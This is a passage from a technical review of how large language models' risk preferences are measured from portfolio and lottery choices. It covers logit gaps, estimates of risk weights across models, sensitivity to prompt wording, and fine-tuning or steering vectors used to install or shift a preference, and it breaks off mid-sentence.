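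They then sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle. The rate fell as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest. Random answers would produce cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible combinations of answers to the three pairwise comparisons are cycles. This is good evidence of transitivity, but many of the comparisons are easy, such as a kayak against an asteroid strike, and don't show whether a model can consistently rank closer options, such as a kayak and a parrot.

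Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility to each outcome, using a Thurstonian model. Like the logit model, it adds random noise to each option's utility, but the noise follows a normal distribution and each outcome has its own variance. The same difference in average utility can therefore produce a strong preference in one pair and a weak one in another. The portfolio study's constant κ does not allow this, so a good Thurstonian fit doesn't show that κ is constant. The fit was better for larger language models, but the researchers measured it by whether the Thurstonian model predicted the favoured outcome in each new pair, which again tests the ranking of outcomes more than the strength of preferences.

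The researchers interpret a persistent choice of "A" in both orders as indifference, because averaging the two orders made the utilities fit better. Position also decides more portfolio choices when the options are close, which is consistent with their interpretation. But averaging would improve the fit even if position bias were only a distortion of real preferences. It can also hide a preference, as averaging the two layouts' probabilities does for portfolios. If listing an option first adds 5 logits and the model prefers one outcome by 1 logit, then in about four out of five such comparisons the model will answer "A" all ten times in each order, and the researchers will record a 50–50 split.

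Mazeika and colleagues also ran a test that bears more directly on risk. In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by probability. If a model gives \$0 a utility of 0 and \$100 a utility of 1, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.5. They measured the utility of such gambles from the model's choices and compared it with this average. The error shrank as models became more capable, but it did not disappear. The same was true for events with unstated probabilities, such as a party winning an election, where the model had valued each candidate separately. For these events, the correlation between error and general knowledge was only about −0.68.

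For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the measured utilities also correlated highly across seven languages, different option labels and reworded questions. But the outcomes included things as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike, so the correlation would stay high even if outcomes with similar utilities often swapped places in the ranking. When models answered in their own words, for example about which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest ones named the option with the highest measured utility just over 60% of the time.

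Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, the four axioms that together imply expected utility. Independence requires that someone who prefers X to Y also prefer a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z. It is a different axiom from independence of irrelevant alternatives. They scored each model by the share of its decisions that satisfied the axioms, and models that wrote out their thinking before answering scored consistently higher than models that didn't. They concluded that models without thinking often fail basic requirements of rationality, and therefore estimated utilities only for models that think.

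Buchanan and Foster tested models that answered without thinking and found them largely consistent. Differences between the tests could explain the disagreement. Every portfolio menu shows the same two numbers for each option, and none asks the model to combine gambles, so the portfolio results don't test the independence axiom of expected utility. Yet their formula, $V = \mu - \beta R$, is an expected utility, so it relies on that axiom. A model could trade off return and standard deviation consistently and still violate the axiom when a prompt lists outcomes and probabilities.

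Thinking doesn't remove every inconsistency. With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took a gamble almost exactly when its expected value exceeded the sure amount. But when Tak and colleagues had it choose between money now and more money later, it required a smaller premium for a longer wait.

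## Estimating how risk averse the model is

Several hundred corrected gaps are enough to estimate both numbers in the utility formula, β (the weight on risk) and κ (the number of logits per unit of utility). Buchanan and Foster use a regression when they can read the logits and a likelihood method when they see only letters.

### Two slopes and their ratio

Let Δz be the position-corrected gap on a menu, and let Δμ and ΔR be portfolio A's return and R minus portfolio B's. The regression is

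$$\Delta z = \theta_1\,\Delta\mu + \theta_2\,\Delta R + \eta,$$

where η is the part of the gap that the formula misses. There is no constant term, because the mirror correction has already removed the position bias. Least squares picks the two slopes that make the sum of the squared η as small as possible. The utility formula implies a gap of κΔμ − κβΔR, so κ = θ₁ and β = −θ₂/θ₁.

Two menus with invented gaps show how this works:

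| Portfolio A | Portfolio B | Δμ | ΔR | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10% | 12%, 20% | −7 | −419 | −2.662 |
| 8%, 20% | 10%, 35% | −2 | −861 | +0.722 |

The model leans towards the riskier portfolio in the first menu and the safer one in the second. The two equations are

$$-7\theta_1 - 419\theta_2 = -2.662, \qquad -2\theta_1 - 861\theta_2 = 0.722.$$

We double the first equation, multiply the second by 7 and subtract, which leaves 5,189θ₂ = −10.378, so θ₂ = −0.002. Either equation then gives θ₁ = 0.5. The model's κ is 0.5, and its β is 0.002/0.5 = 0.004.

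Doubling every gap in the table would double both slopes and leave their ratio at 0.004, so researchers can compare the risk aversion of two models even if one produces much larger logits than the other.

### When only the letters are visible

For closed models, Buchanan and Foster work with the probability that the model answers A on menu $j$:

$$p_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \gamma_1 \Delta\mu_j + \gamma_2 \Delta R_j)}}, \qquad \gamma_1 = \frac{\kappa}{\tau}, \quad \gamma_2 = -\frac{\kappa\beta}{\tau}.$$

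Here α is the average advantage of label A and τ is the temperature. If the model answers A in $Y_j$ of $n_j$ valid replies, the log-likelihood is

$$\sum_j \left[\,Y_j \ln p_j + (n_j - Y_j)\ln(1 - p_j)\right],$$

and the estimates are the values of α, γ₁ and γ₂ that make it as large as possible. In other words, they make the observed answers as probable as the formula allows. Then β = −γ₂/γ₁, and the temperature cancels.

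A researcher must know the temperature to recover κ, and sometimes doesn't. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, fitted choice formulas to nine models through OpenRouter. They requested a temperature of 0.5, but OpenRouter doesn't report the temperature applied, and three of the models may have run at a different one.

The two menus above show how sampling affects the estimates. With κ = 0.5, β = 0.004 and no position bias, the model answers A 6.5% of the time on the first menu and 67% on the second. Suppose we sample 20 replies to each menu and get one A on the first and 13 on the second. The best-fitting values are then κ = 0.54 and β = 0.0037. With two A's on the first menu instead of one, they would be κ = 0.41 and β = 0.0041, so a single reply changes κ by nearly a quarter and β by about a tenth. With no A's on the first menu, there would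 be no finite estimate, because a larger gap would always make the data more probable. Sampling sixteen thousand replies per model largely solves this problem.

### Estimates for twelve models

Buchanan and Foster get a positive β for every model, listed here from most to least risk averse:

| Model | β | κ | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.098 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 0.886 |
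| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.249 | 0.911 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.007 | 0.381 | 0.822 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet (closed) | 0.005 | 0.284 | 0.425 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.162 | 0.939 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.482 | 0.977 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (closed) | 0.004 | 0.393 | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 0.004 | 0.488 | 0.750 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (closed) | 0.004 | 1.044 | 0.886 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.632 | 0.936 |
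| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.311 | 0.889 |

For open-weight models, the measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the gaps that the formula explains. For closed models, it is a pseudo-R², which is a different measure.

A β of 0.003 or 0.011 means little by itself, so suppose someone holds a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. The return she needs before she will accept a standard deviation of 40% solves

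$$\mu - \beta(\mu^2 + 1600) = 10 - 1000\beta.$$

| β | Return needed at a 40% standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.003 | 12.3% |
| 0.005 | 14.0% |
| 0.007 | 16.0% |
| 0.009 | 18.5% |
| 0.011 | 21.9% |

At one end of the range, a chooser needs two extra percentage points of return to move from this portfolio to one with a 40% standard deviation, and at the other end it needs nearly twelve. Returns in the menus stop at 18%, so the last two rows are extrapolations. Within the menus, a chooser with a β of 0.009 or more would never make this move.

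Converting β to ω, a measure of risk aversion that economists use for people, gives another sense of scale. For an amount of money $m$ and utility $u$, ω equals $-m\,u''(m)/u'(m)$. If the portfolio is the investor's entire wealth, worth 100 before any return, the quadratic utility function gives ω = 200β at a return of zero. The twelve models then range from about 0.6 to 2.3. Apesteguia and Ballester's estimates for the most risk-averse fifth of their Danish adults, 1.5 to 1.9, fall inside that range. The comparison is rough because their ω applies to prize money rather than total wealth.

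### Standard errors and wording

The standard errors in the main results are tiny. The largest for β is 0.0004, for Llama 3.1 8B, and several round to zero at four decimal places. Buchanan and Foster compute them with the delta method, which approximates the variance of a ratio from the variances of its parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_1) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta_1,\hat\theta_2) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_2)}{\kappa^2}.$$

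An open-weight model always produces the same logits for the same prompt, so the logits contain no sampling noise. As Buchanan and Foster note, any scatter around the regression comes from the formula's failure to describe the model. The standard error of β therefore indicates roughly how much β would move if the researcher drew other menus of the same type and used the same prompt.

It doesn't measure how much β would change with a different prompt. Buchanan and Foster repeated the estimate for the open-weight models with two other wordings. The compact one reads "A: expected return = 5%; standard deviation = 10%." The neutral one tells the model that it is "comparing" two portfolios and asks it to "select" one. They also repeated the estimate with the original wording and randomly drawn menus. The last column is calculated from the three wordings.

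| Model | β, original wording | β, compact | β, neutral | β, random menus | Standard error, original | Standard deviation across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0100 | 0.0003 | 0.0040 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0096 | 0.0004 | 0.0045 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0080 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | 0.0051 | under 0.0001 | 0.0010 |
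| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 | under 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | 0.0030 | under 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0031 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

The ranking depends much more on the wording of the prompt than on the menus, since changing the menus only makes the two Qwen models swap places. Llama 3.1 8B is the second most risk-averse of the seven models with the original wording but the least risk-averse with the compact wording, where its β of 0.00015 makes it almost risk neutral. The return it would need to accept the 40% standard deviation falls from 18.6% to 10.1%, and Ministral's falls from 22.6% to 13.4%. The three models with the highest β in the main results are also the three whose β varies most with wording, so much of the reported fourfold range may depend on one prompt.

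The sign of β is more robust than its size. All 21 combinations of model and wording give a positive β, although Llama's estimate of 0.00015, with a standard error of about 0.0001, is barely distinguishable from zero. The estimates for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B stay within about a fifth of their original values. The results therefore give decent support for calling Gemma 4 moderately risk averse on portfolio menus, but not for calling Ministral more risk averse than Gemma 4.

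A better report would sample wordings as well as menus. A researcher could write twenty or thirty paraphrases, estimate β with each, and publish the average, the standard deviation across paraphrases, and the lowest and highest values. With an open-weight model, each wording takes 1,360 short passes, so thirty would take about 41,000. The standard error within a wording is still worth reporting, but only as a measure of how well the formula fits. The standard deviations in the table are rough because they come from only three wordings.

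Buchanan and Foster did not vary the wording for the closed models (GPT-4o, the two Claude models and Gemini), so there is no estimate of how much uncertainty the wording adds for them. The language of the prompt may matter too. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini answer lottery questions as if they were real survey respondents, and also translated the prompt into Chinese for the respondents from Hong Kong and Nanjing. Both models' predictions were further from the real answers in Chinese than in English, and GPT-4o was less robust to the change than o1-mini.

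Marks and Vollberg are more explicit about what their intervals cover. They ran each model as 30 simulated participants, each with its own randomly drawn questions, and repeatedly resampled whole participants to see how much the estimates varied. They state that the resulting intervals reflect the choice of questions, their order and random sampling, for one model version and one set of prompts. They write that any wider claim requires repeating the experiment with other models and framings.

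### The weaker fit of the closed models

The pseudo-R² for Claude 4.6 Sonnet is 0.425, far below the R² of any open-weight model, but the two measures are on different scales. A pseudo-R² usually measures how much the formula improves the log-likelihood over a model that ignores the portfolios. Because the answers are random draws, even the correct formula scores well below 1 when choices are close. It would score about 0.16 if every gap had a size of 1, and about 0.72 if every gap had a size of 3.

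The menus also put Sonnet at a disadvantage. The algorithm that selects them favours large differences between the options, including menus where one option has both a much higher return and much higher risk, such as a return of 2% with a standard deviation of 10% against 18% with 55%. A chooser with β = 0.0049 would be indifferent between those two options, and Sonnet's estimate is 0.005, so the formula predicts that Sonnet would choose each about half the time.

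A rough calculation can separate this effect from a real misfit. If a third of the menus resembled that one, a third added 16 points of return for little risk, and a third added 45 points of standard deviation for one point of return, an exactly correct formula would give a pseudo-R² of about 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Sonnet. GPT-4o's actual figure of 0.82 is close to its benchmark. Sonnet's is well below its own, so the formula probably misses something in Sonnet's answers. A likely cause is Sonnet's strong position bias, because the single constant α captures only the average bias.

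### Whether the quadratic formula is right

The open-weight models allow a cleaner test of the formula because their gaps contain no sampling noise. On the main menus, the formula explains 89% to 98% of the variation in the gaps. On randomly drawn menus, it explains between 48% for Ministral and 71% for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the drop is due to smaller differences between portfolios, but about half of the variation in Ministral's gaps on these menus comes from something other than μ and R.

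Buchanan and Foster also plot which portfolios each open-weight model except Ministral prefers to a base portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation. The boundary between preferred and rejected portfolios slopes upwards and bends as the formula predicts. But many formulas for a risk-averse chooser predict the same general shape, so the plots are weak evidence for this one. Small changes to the formula have little effect on the estimated risk weight. For instance, replacing R with the variance σ² in the two-menu example gives 0.0043 instead of 0.0040.

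Other rules would give different choices from the quadratic formula. A chooser who compares return per unit of standard deviation prefers a 4% return with a 10% standard deviation to 8% with 25%, because the ratios are 0.4 and 0.32. Doubling every number leaves the ratios unchanged, so she also prefers 8% with 20% to 16% with 50%. Under the quadratic formula, a chooser with β = 0.005 takes the riskier portfolio in the first pair and the safer one in the second, because the β at which a chooser is indifferent is 0.0070 for the first pair and 0.0035 for the second. All four portfolios are in the grid that Buchanan and Foster used. They could test for such rules with their existing data by adding a term to the regression, such as the difference in standard deviation, and checking whether it improves the fit on menus left out of the estimate.

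The choice of formula matters most when the stakes change. Song and colleagues fitted the constant-ω formula, and their Hong Kong lotteries are the Sydney ones with every amount multiplied by 100. One Sydney lottery offers a choice between a sure 8 and an even chance of 0.5 or 20. With constant ω, multiplying all the amounts by 100 doesn't change which option is preferred. With the quadratic formula, the β at which a chooser is indifferent falls from 0.0165 to 0.000165, so someone with a fixed β of 0.01 would take the small gamble and refuse the large one. Song and colleagues' two models were more risk averse than the people they imitated, but this result concerns the models' predictions of other people's choices, not the choices the models would make for themselves.

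### Five formulas for the same gambles

Marks and Vollberg tested competing formulas directly. Each of nine models made 90 choices per simulated participant between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with gains and losses of £0.20 to £12. The models wrote their answers in ordinary replies, so the study uses choices and not logits. As in the portfolio study, the probability of gambling is a logit function of the difference in value, and the five formulas differ in how they compute the value:

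- Expected value uses the money amounts as they are.
- Expected utility raises each amount to a power α, with the sign kept for losses.
- Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, also multiplies losses by a factor λ. People typically have a λ of about 2, meaning that a loss weighs twice as much as an equal gain.
- Full prospect theory allows separate powers for gains and losses.
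- The fifth formula replaces money with the model's own ratings of how good or bad each outcome would feel.

They compared the formulas using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is twice the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty for each parameter. Researchers usually treat a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence for the formula with the lower BIC.

| Model | Expected value | Expected utility | Prospect theory | Full prospect theory |
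|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 879 | 886 | 872 | 736 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1,890 | 1,335 | 1,273 | 1,280 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,521 | 2,158 | 2,147 | 2,041 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3,527 | 3,370 | 2,709 | 2,681 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3,751 | 3,555 | 3,560 | 3,424 |

One of the two versions of prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine models. The estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, with most close to 1, so the good fit doesn't mean that the models weigh losses as people do. Five of the models followed expected value closely, taking the gamble on at least 94% of the trials where it was worth more and at most 10% of those where it was worth less. When the gamble and the sure amount had equal expected value, most models took the sure amount, and prospect theory fitted better largely because it captured this.

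The quadratic formula was not among the five, and it could capture much of the same pattern. For an even chance of winning or losing £5, the expected-utility formula that Marks and Vollberg used gives a value of zero, the same as not gambling, so it can't explain a model that always refuses. The quadratic formula gives −25β, which is negative for any risk-averse chooser. Their comparison therefore shows that a formula needs to make fair bets unattractive. It doesn't show that prospect theory would beat the portfolio study's quadratic formula, because nobody has tested that formula on these gambles.

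Fitting a formula gives a parameter value even when the formula predicts choices badly, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick. The model gambled on 32% of the trials where the gamble was worth more and 23% of those where it was worth less. All the money-based formulas predicted its choices worse than a constant probability of gambling would, yet its fitted λ was 1.59, the highest of the nine models. The feelings formula had the lowest BIC for this model, which Marks and Vollberg attribute to the formula's flexibility and not to any influence of feelings on choice.

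When a model chooses very consistently, its choices can narrow a risk parameter only to a range. In a second study, Marks and Vollberg framed the choices as stock trades and tested only GPT-5 nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. In most conditions, both models picked the better option almost every time and refused fair bets. Any λ slightly above 1 reproduces those answers, so the researchers do not interpret λ when a formula predicts at least 98% of choices correctly. The same problem would arise for β if a closed model always gave the same answer to each portfolio menu.

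Two models appear in both studies, and Llama 3.1 70B leans towards caution in both. GPT-4o mini has a β of 0.004 on the portfolio menus, which makes it mildly risk averse. On these gambles, however, it took the risk 54% of the time even when the sure amount had the higher expected value, and its λ was below 1. The two studies differ in wording, answer format and temperature, so the cause of this discrepancy is unclear. Whatever the cause, GPT-4o mini's β from the portfolio menus doesn't predict its choices when the prompt lists the outcomes.

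### Risk aversion or distorted probabilities

A risk-aversion parameter can also reflect something other than a dislike of risk. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and 120 people on a betting task in which a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets on the colour. The paper's formula has separate parameters for risk aversion, choice consistency, bias towards one colour and distortion of the stated probabilities.

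All five models distorted probabilities more than people did, treating likely events as even more likely. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out as more risk averse than people, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as less risk averse. A model that treats an 80% chance as 90% would bet more, so a formula without the distortion parameter would make it look less risk averse than it is. The portfolio menus include no probabilities, so they can't separate distortion from risk aversion.

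The last three models' bets are not enough to show that they are strongly risk-seeking, which is how Li and colleagues describe them. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% at every ratio of red to blue. If a right guess wins as much as a wrong one loses, a risk-neutral player who always backs the more common colour should stake the maximum, because every such bet has a positive expected value. The GPT-4o result is easier to compare, because the study used the same version as Buchanan and Foster, who found GPT-4o the most risk averse of their five closed models.

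### Mapping preferences without a formula

A researcher can also estimate a model's preferences without choosing a formula in advance. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) maps the preferences of Gemma 2 9B over every gamble with prizes of \$0, \$50 and \$100. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each gamble is a point in a triangle, with a sure prize at each corner.

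They offered the model two gambles, kept the one it chose, replaced the other with a randomly drawn gamble and repeated this for 3,000 choices, with the order randomised each time. The gambles that the model keeps form a chain that spends more time at points the model likes. If the model accepts a new gamble $z'$ over the current one $z$ with probability

$$\frac{\pi(z')}{\pi(z) + \pi(z')},$$

the chain visits each gamble in proportion to π. This is the softmax rule for two options, with the logarithm of π in place of the logit. A gamble with 2.7 times the density of another is therefore one logit better, and the map is a picture of the logit gaps.

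Economists use this triangle to distinguish theories of risky choice. Under expected utility, if \$0 has utility 0 and \$100 has utility 1, a gamble's value is $p_{100} + a\,p_{50}$, where $a$ is the utility of \$50. Gambles of equal value therefore lie on straight, parallel lines. The quadratic formula is a form of expected utility, so it also predicts straight, parallel lines. Versions of prospect theory that distort probabilities predict lines that curve and change slope.

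Zhu and colleagues used their map to find a way of changing the model's risk preferences, not to test these predictions. They report that it has finer gradations than a second map, which they made by asking Gemma to state the sure amount it would accept for each gamble. The two methods therefore give different results for the same model and gambles. The map of choices is also blurred, because randomising the order of the options flattens the measured preferences when a model has a position bias, and because the researchers smoothed the 3,000 points before plotting them. Either step could produce a curved or uneven contour.

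Because Gemma 2 is open-weight, a researcher can test the straight-line prediction without a map, using two menus. In the first, X is a sure \$50, and Y gives a 75% chance of \$50, a 15% chance of \$100 and a 10% chance of nothing. In the second, X gives a 40% chance of \$50 and otherwise nothing, and Y gives a 15% chance of \$50, a 15% chance of \$100 and a 70% chance of nothing. Moving from X to Y changes the three probabilities by the same amounts in both menus, so expected utility requires the same position-corrected gap in both, whatever the utility of \$50. Many people choose differently in the two menus of such a pair. A large difference between the model's two gaps would rule out the quadratic formula for gambles of this kind, whatever its β.

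## Checking the method on a model with a known risk preference

Checking the method requires a model whose β is already known. No language model comes with a known β, so Buchanan and Foster made two that should have one. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, continuing its training on a narrow task, until its logit gaps matched the utility formula with a β they had chosen. The targets were 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and 0.0045. The untuned model has a β of 0.0091 with the same prompt. They then measured both tuned models as before, on menus left out of the training.

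### Training the gap

For each training menu, the formula gives the gap that a chooser with the target β* would have. Training changes the model's parameters to bring its own gap $g_m$ closer to that value, by reducing

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[g_m - \kappa\,(\Delta\mu_m - \beta^*\Delta R_m)\right]^2 .$$

With κ = 1 and β* = 0.0001, the target gap for the example menu is −7 + 419 × 0.0001 = −6.96, so the tuned model should choose the 12% portfolio about 999 times in 1,000. The untuned model's position-corrected gap for the same menu is −0.12, so training has to make the gap more than fifty times as large.

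The main text gives this squared loss, but according to the appendix, the training used a Huber loss. That loss is quadratic for errors of up to one logit and linear for larger ones, so a few menus with very large errors don't dominate the total.

The training menus had returns from 2% to 26% and standard deviations from 10% to 80%. The test menus were new pairs from within these ranges.

### What came back

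| Target β | Recovered β | Standard error | Recovered κ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 1.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.719 | 0.994 |

Buchanan and Foster's estimates miss the low target by about four of their reported standard errors and the high target by about three and a half, so neither target lies within its 95% confidence interval, although they write that both do. The misses hardly matter in practice. Someone with a β of 0.0045 who holds a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation needs a 13.52% return to accept a standard deviation of 40%, and someone with a β of 0.00456 needs 13.58%.

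It is also unclear whether the misses come from the measurement or the training. The target is the β that training aimed for, which may differ from the β the model learned. The second model's gaps may follow a β of 0.00456, in which case the measurement is right and the training was slightly off.

### Penalties for position bias and third-option effects

A model can match the target β and still react to irrelevant features of the menu, as happened in Buchanan and Foster's first version of the training. The low-target model's recovered β was 0.0001, with an R² of 0.9997, but its independence index was only 0.355. This index measures whether a clearly worse third portfolio changes the odds between the other two.

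Their second version added several penalties to the loss. To reduce position bias, they penalised any gap between identical portfolios, and any menu and its mirror whose gaps didn't add up to zero. To reduce third-option effects, they added a worse portfolio C, showed the three options in all six orders, and penalised the model when the gap between A and B moved away from the target or from the model's own gap without C. Smaller additions penalised preference cycles, probability on tokens other than the labels, and gaps that changed too fast or too slowly as return and risk varied.

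| Model | Identical-option score | Independence index | Transitivity | κ | Third-option shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.994 | 0.039 | 4.2 |
| Target 0.0001, first version | 0.606 | 0.355 | 1.000 | 0.733 | 2.1 |
| Target 0.0001, second version | 0.994 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 1.001 | 0.1 |
| Target 0.0045, first version | 0.997 | 0.587 | 0.999 | 0.660 | 1.3 |
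| Target 0.0045, second version | 0.987 | 0.800 | 0.958 | 0.719 | 0.6 |

The last column is calculated from the index and κ, as in the earlier comparison of twelve models.

The second low-target run also used more training menus and a fixed κ, so the rise from 0.355 to 0.948 is not due to the penalties alone. The gain is large only relative to the first version, since the untuned model already scored 0.920. But the untuned model scored that high in large part because its κ was tiny. The third portfolio's effect fell from 4.2 to 0.1 points of return, which is a real improvement.

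The high-target models give a cleaner comparison because the second version kept the original training menus. The index rose from 0.587 to 0.800, but transitivity fell, with five of 120 triads now forming a cycle. The loss includes a penalty for cycles, but the penalty has no effect in runs without suitable examples, and the published list of training menus contains no triads.

### Three values of κ

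Buchanan and Foster chose the fixed κ by training three otherwise identical models with the low target:

| Target κ | Recovered κ | Independence index | Third-option shift in logits | Third-option shift in points of return | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.001 | 0.948 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.933 |
| 2 | 2.003 | 0.857 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.740 |
| 4 | 3.991 | 0.497 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 0.783 |

The measurement recovered all three values of κ to within a quarter of a percent. The independence index fell from 0.948 to 0.497, which Buchanan and Foster attribute to the model becoming more sensitive to the content of each option as κ increases. Because the index measures shifts in logits, it would have dropped to about 0.80 at κ = 4 even if the third portfolio's effect had stayed at 0.10 points of return. The rest of the fall occurred because that effect nearly tripled.

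They picked κ = 1 and argue that the choice can't bias β because β is a ratio. They could have tested this with the three runs, but they report the recovered β only for κ = 1.

All three runs scored lower on continuity than the untuned model, which had a perfect score. At κ = 1, there were two paths between a worse and a better portfolio along which the model was never indifferent to the reference. Buchanan and Foster started a run with more precise arithmetic to test whether rounding was the cause, but did not finish it.

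### What the recovery establishes

The training loss and the regression use the same equation, so least squares must return κ and β if a model's gaps follow κ(Δμ − βΔR) exactly. Recovering these values therefore shows that fine-tuning can teach a model the formula, that the model applies it to new menus, and that the estimation code has no gross error, such as a reversed sign. It does not show that an untuned model has a preference of this form.

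The check could also miss some errors because the training and the test share code. Both count every spelling of a letter, including the lower-case "a" that might be an article. If counting this way distorts the gap, the training fits the model to the distorted gap, and the test measures the same distorted gap.

The check also doesn't test how the estimator behaves when the formula is wrong. This matters because the formula fits the untuned models much less well on random menus than on the main ones. Researchers could train a copy of Llama to choose by return per unit of standard deviation, then see what β the regression produces and whether R² is low enough to show that the formula fits poorly.

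It is also unclear whether the tuning changed a preference or only the response to one prompt. With the compact wording, the untuned Llama already has a β of 0.00015, close to the low target. Buchanan and Foster report no measurements of the tuned models with other wordings, after reasoning, or on gambles that list outcomes. Their claim that an installed preference "governs how the model resolves tradeoffs" is much broader than their evidence, which consists of one-letter answers to portfolio menus.

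### A harder check

A harder check would train the preference into a model through a different task and then measure it from the logits. For example, researchers could use the utility formula to generate choices between lotteries with listed outcomes, with β set to 0, 0.003, 0.006 and 0.009, and train one copy of a model on each set. None of the copies would see a portfolio menu in training. If the β measured on portfolio menus rose in the same order, the logit gap would reflect something more general than the trained task. The measured values would be unlikely to match the training values exactly, because lotteries and portfolios use different units.

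This training wouldn't need to use logits as targets. Suppose the formula gives A a probability of $p^*$ on some menu, and the training answers are sampled using that probability. The average of the usual next-token loss is then $-p^*\ln p - (1-p^*)\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of A. This loss is smallest at $p = p^*$, so a model that minimizes it also learns the formula's logit gap.

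### Steering a model towards risk

Zhu and colleagues changed Gemma 2 9B's risk preference without retraining it. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers asked Gemma how appealing various gambles were and recorded the activations. They fitted a regression to predict, from those activations, how strongly Gemma preferred each gamble according to the map they had built from its choices. The regression coefficients form a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations should make the model more risk-seeking, and subtracting it should make the model more risk-averse.

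They tested this on four choices, reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" from the logits. One was between an 80% chance of \$4,000 and a sure \$3,000, and another was between a 5% chance of \$100 and a sure \$5. The other two replaced the gains with losses. The vector shifted the choices in the intended directions, and so did a second vector built from Gemma's answers about how much it would pay for gambles. A third vector, built from the difference between words such as "danger" and "safety", had little effect.

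Steering with the first two vectors worked best at layer 39, close to the output. The correlation between these vectors was −0.63 at the first layer and 0.64 at the deepest layer compared. Choices and prices led to similar directions late in the model, which is some evidence that both reflect a common quantity.

This comes closer to the harder check, because the researchers built the vectors from gambles with three outcomes and tested them on others. But they set no target value, so there is no known preference to recover. The sample prompt they print also lists the risky gamble as option A. If all their prompts did, a vector that only made the model favour the letter A would appear to make it risk-seeking. This is less likely because they built the vectors from prompts without letter labels, but repeating the test with the options swapped would settle it.

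Four gambles also can't separate a change in β from a change in κ. If steering made the model less sensitive to everything, its choices would move towards 50:50, which would look like risk-seeking wherever it had preferred the sure amount. Measuring the steered model on several hundred portfolio menus would distinguish the two. The effect of steering also depends on the model's choices before steering. It was negligible for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, which already took the risky option with 100% probability in all four choices.

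### Training on choices from a known formula

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, set target values. They trained six open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on choices between two lotteries, with answers drawn from a known utility function. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the chosen letter, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen letter relative to the rejected one, using the original model as a reference.

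The table shows how often the tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version in the portfolio study, matched the target's choices on new lotteries. The targets use the constant-ω formula, where a negative ω means risk-seeking.

| Target ω | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Target formula itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4% | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| 0.71 | 83.5% | 92.8% | 96.8% |
| −5 | 92.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% |

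The last column is below 100% because the target's choices are partly random. Showing the model up to 40 sample choices in the prompt, without training, did not improve its accuracy.

Matching a target's choices is weaker evidence of a model's risk preference than recovering the target's ω. Choosers with an ω of 0.71 and 1 agree on most lotteries, so a model that matches 92% of choices could have either value. Wang and colleagues could have fitted the constant-ω formula to the tuned models' choices, as they did for the untuned models, and compared the fitted ω with the target.

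The training carried over to other tasks to some extent. With four lotteries to choose from, the DPO-trained Llama matched the target 78% to 83% of the time for these three values of ω, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, it scored 25.6 before training, 28.9 after training with ω = −5, and 24.9 with ω = 1. In all six models, the risk-seeking target gave the highest score. But prompting the untuned Llama to act as an aggressive investor raised its score much more than training did, to 42.2.

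The training method would also affect a logit reading of these models. With randomly drawn answers, the DPO loss is smallest when

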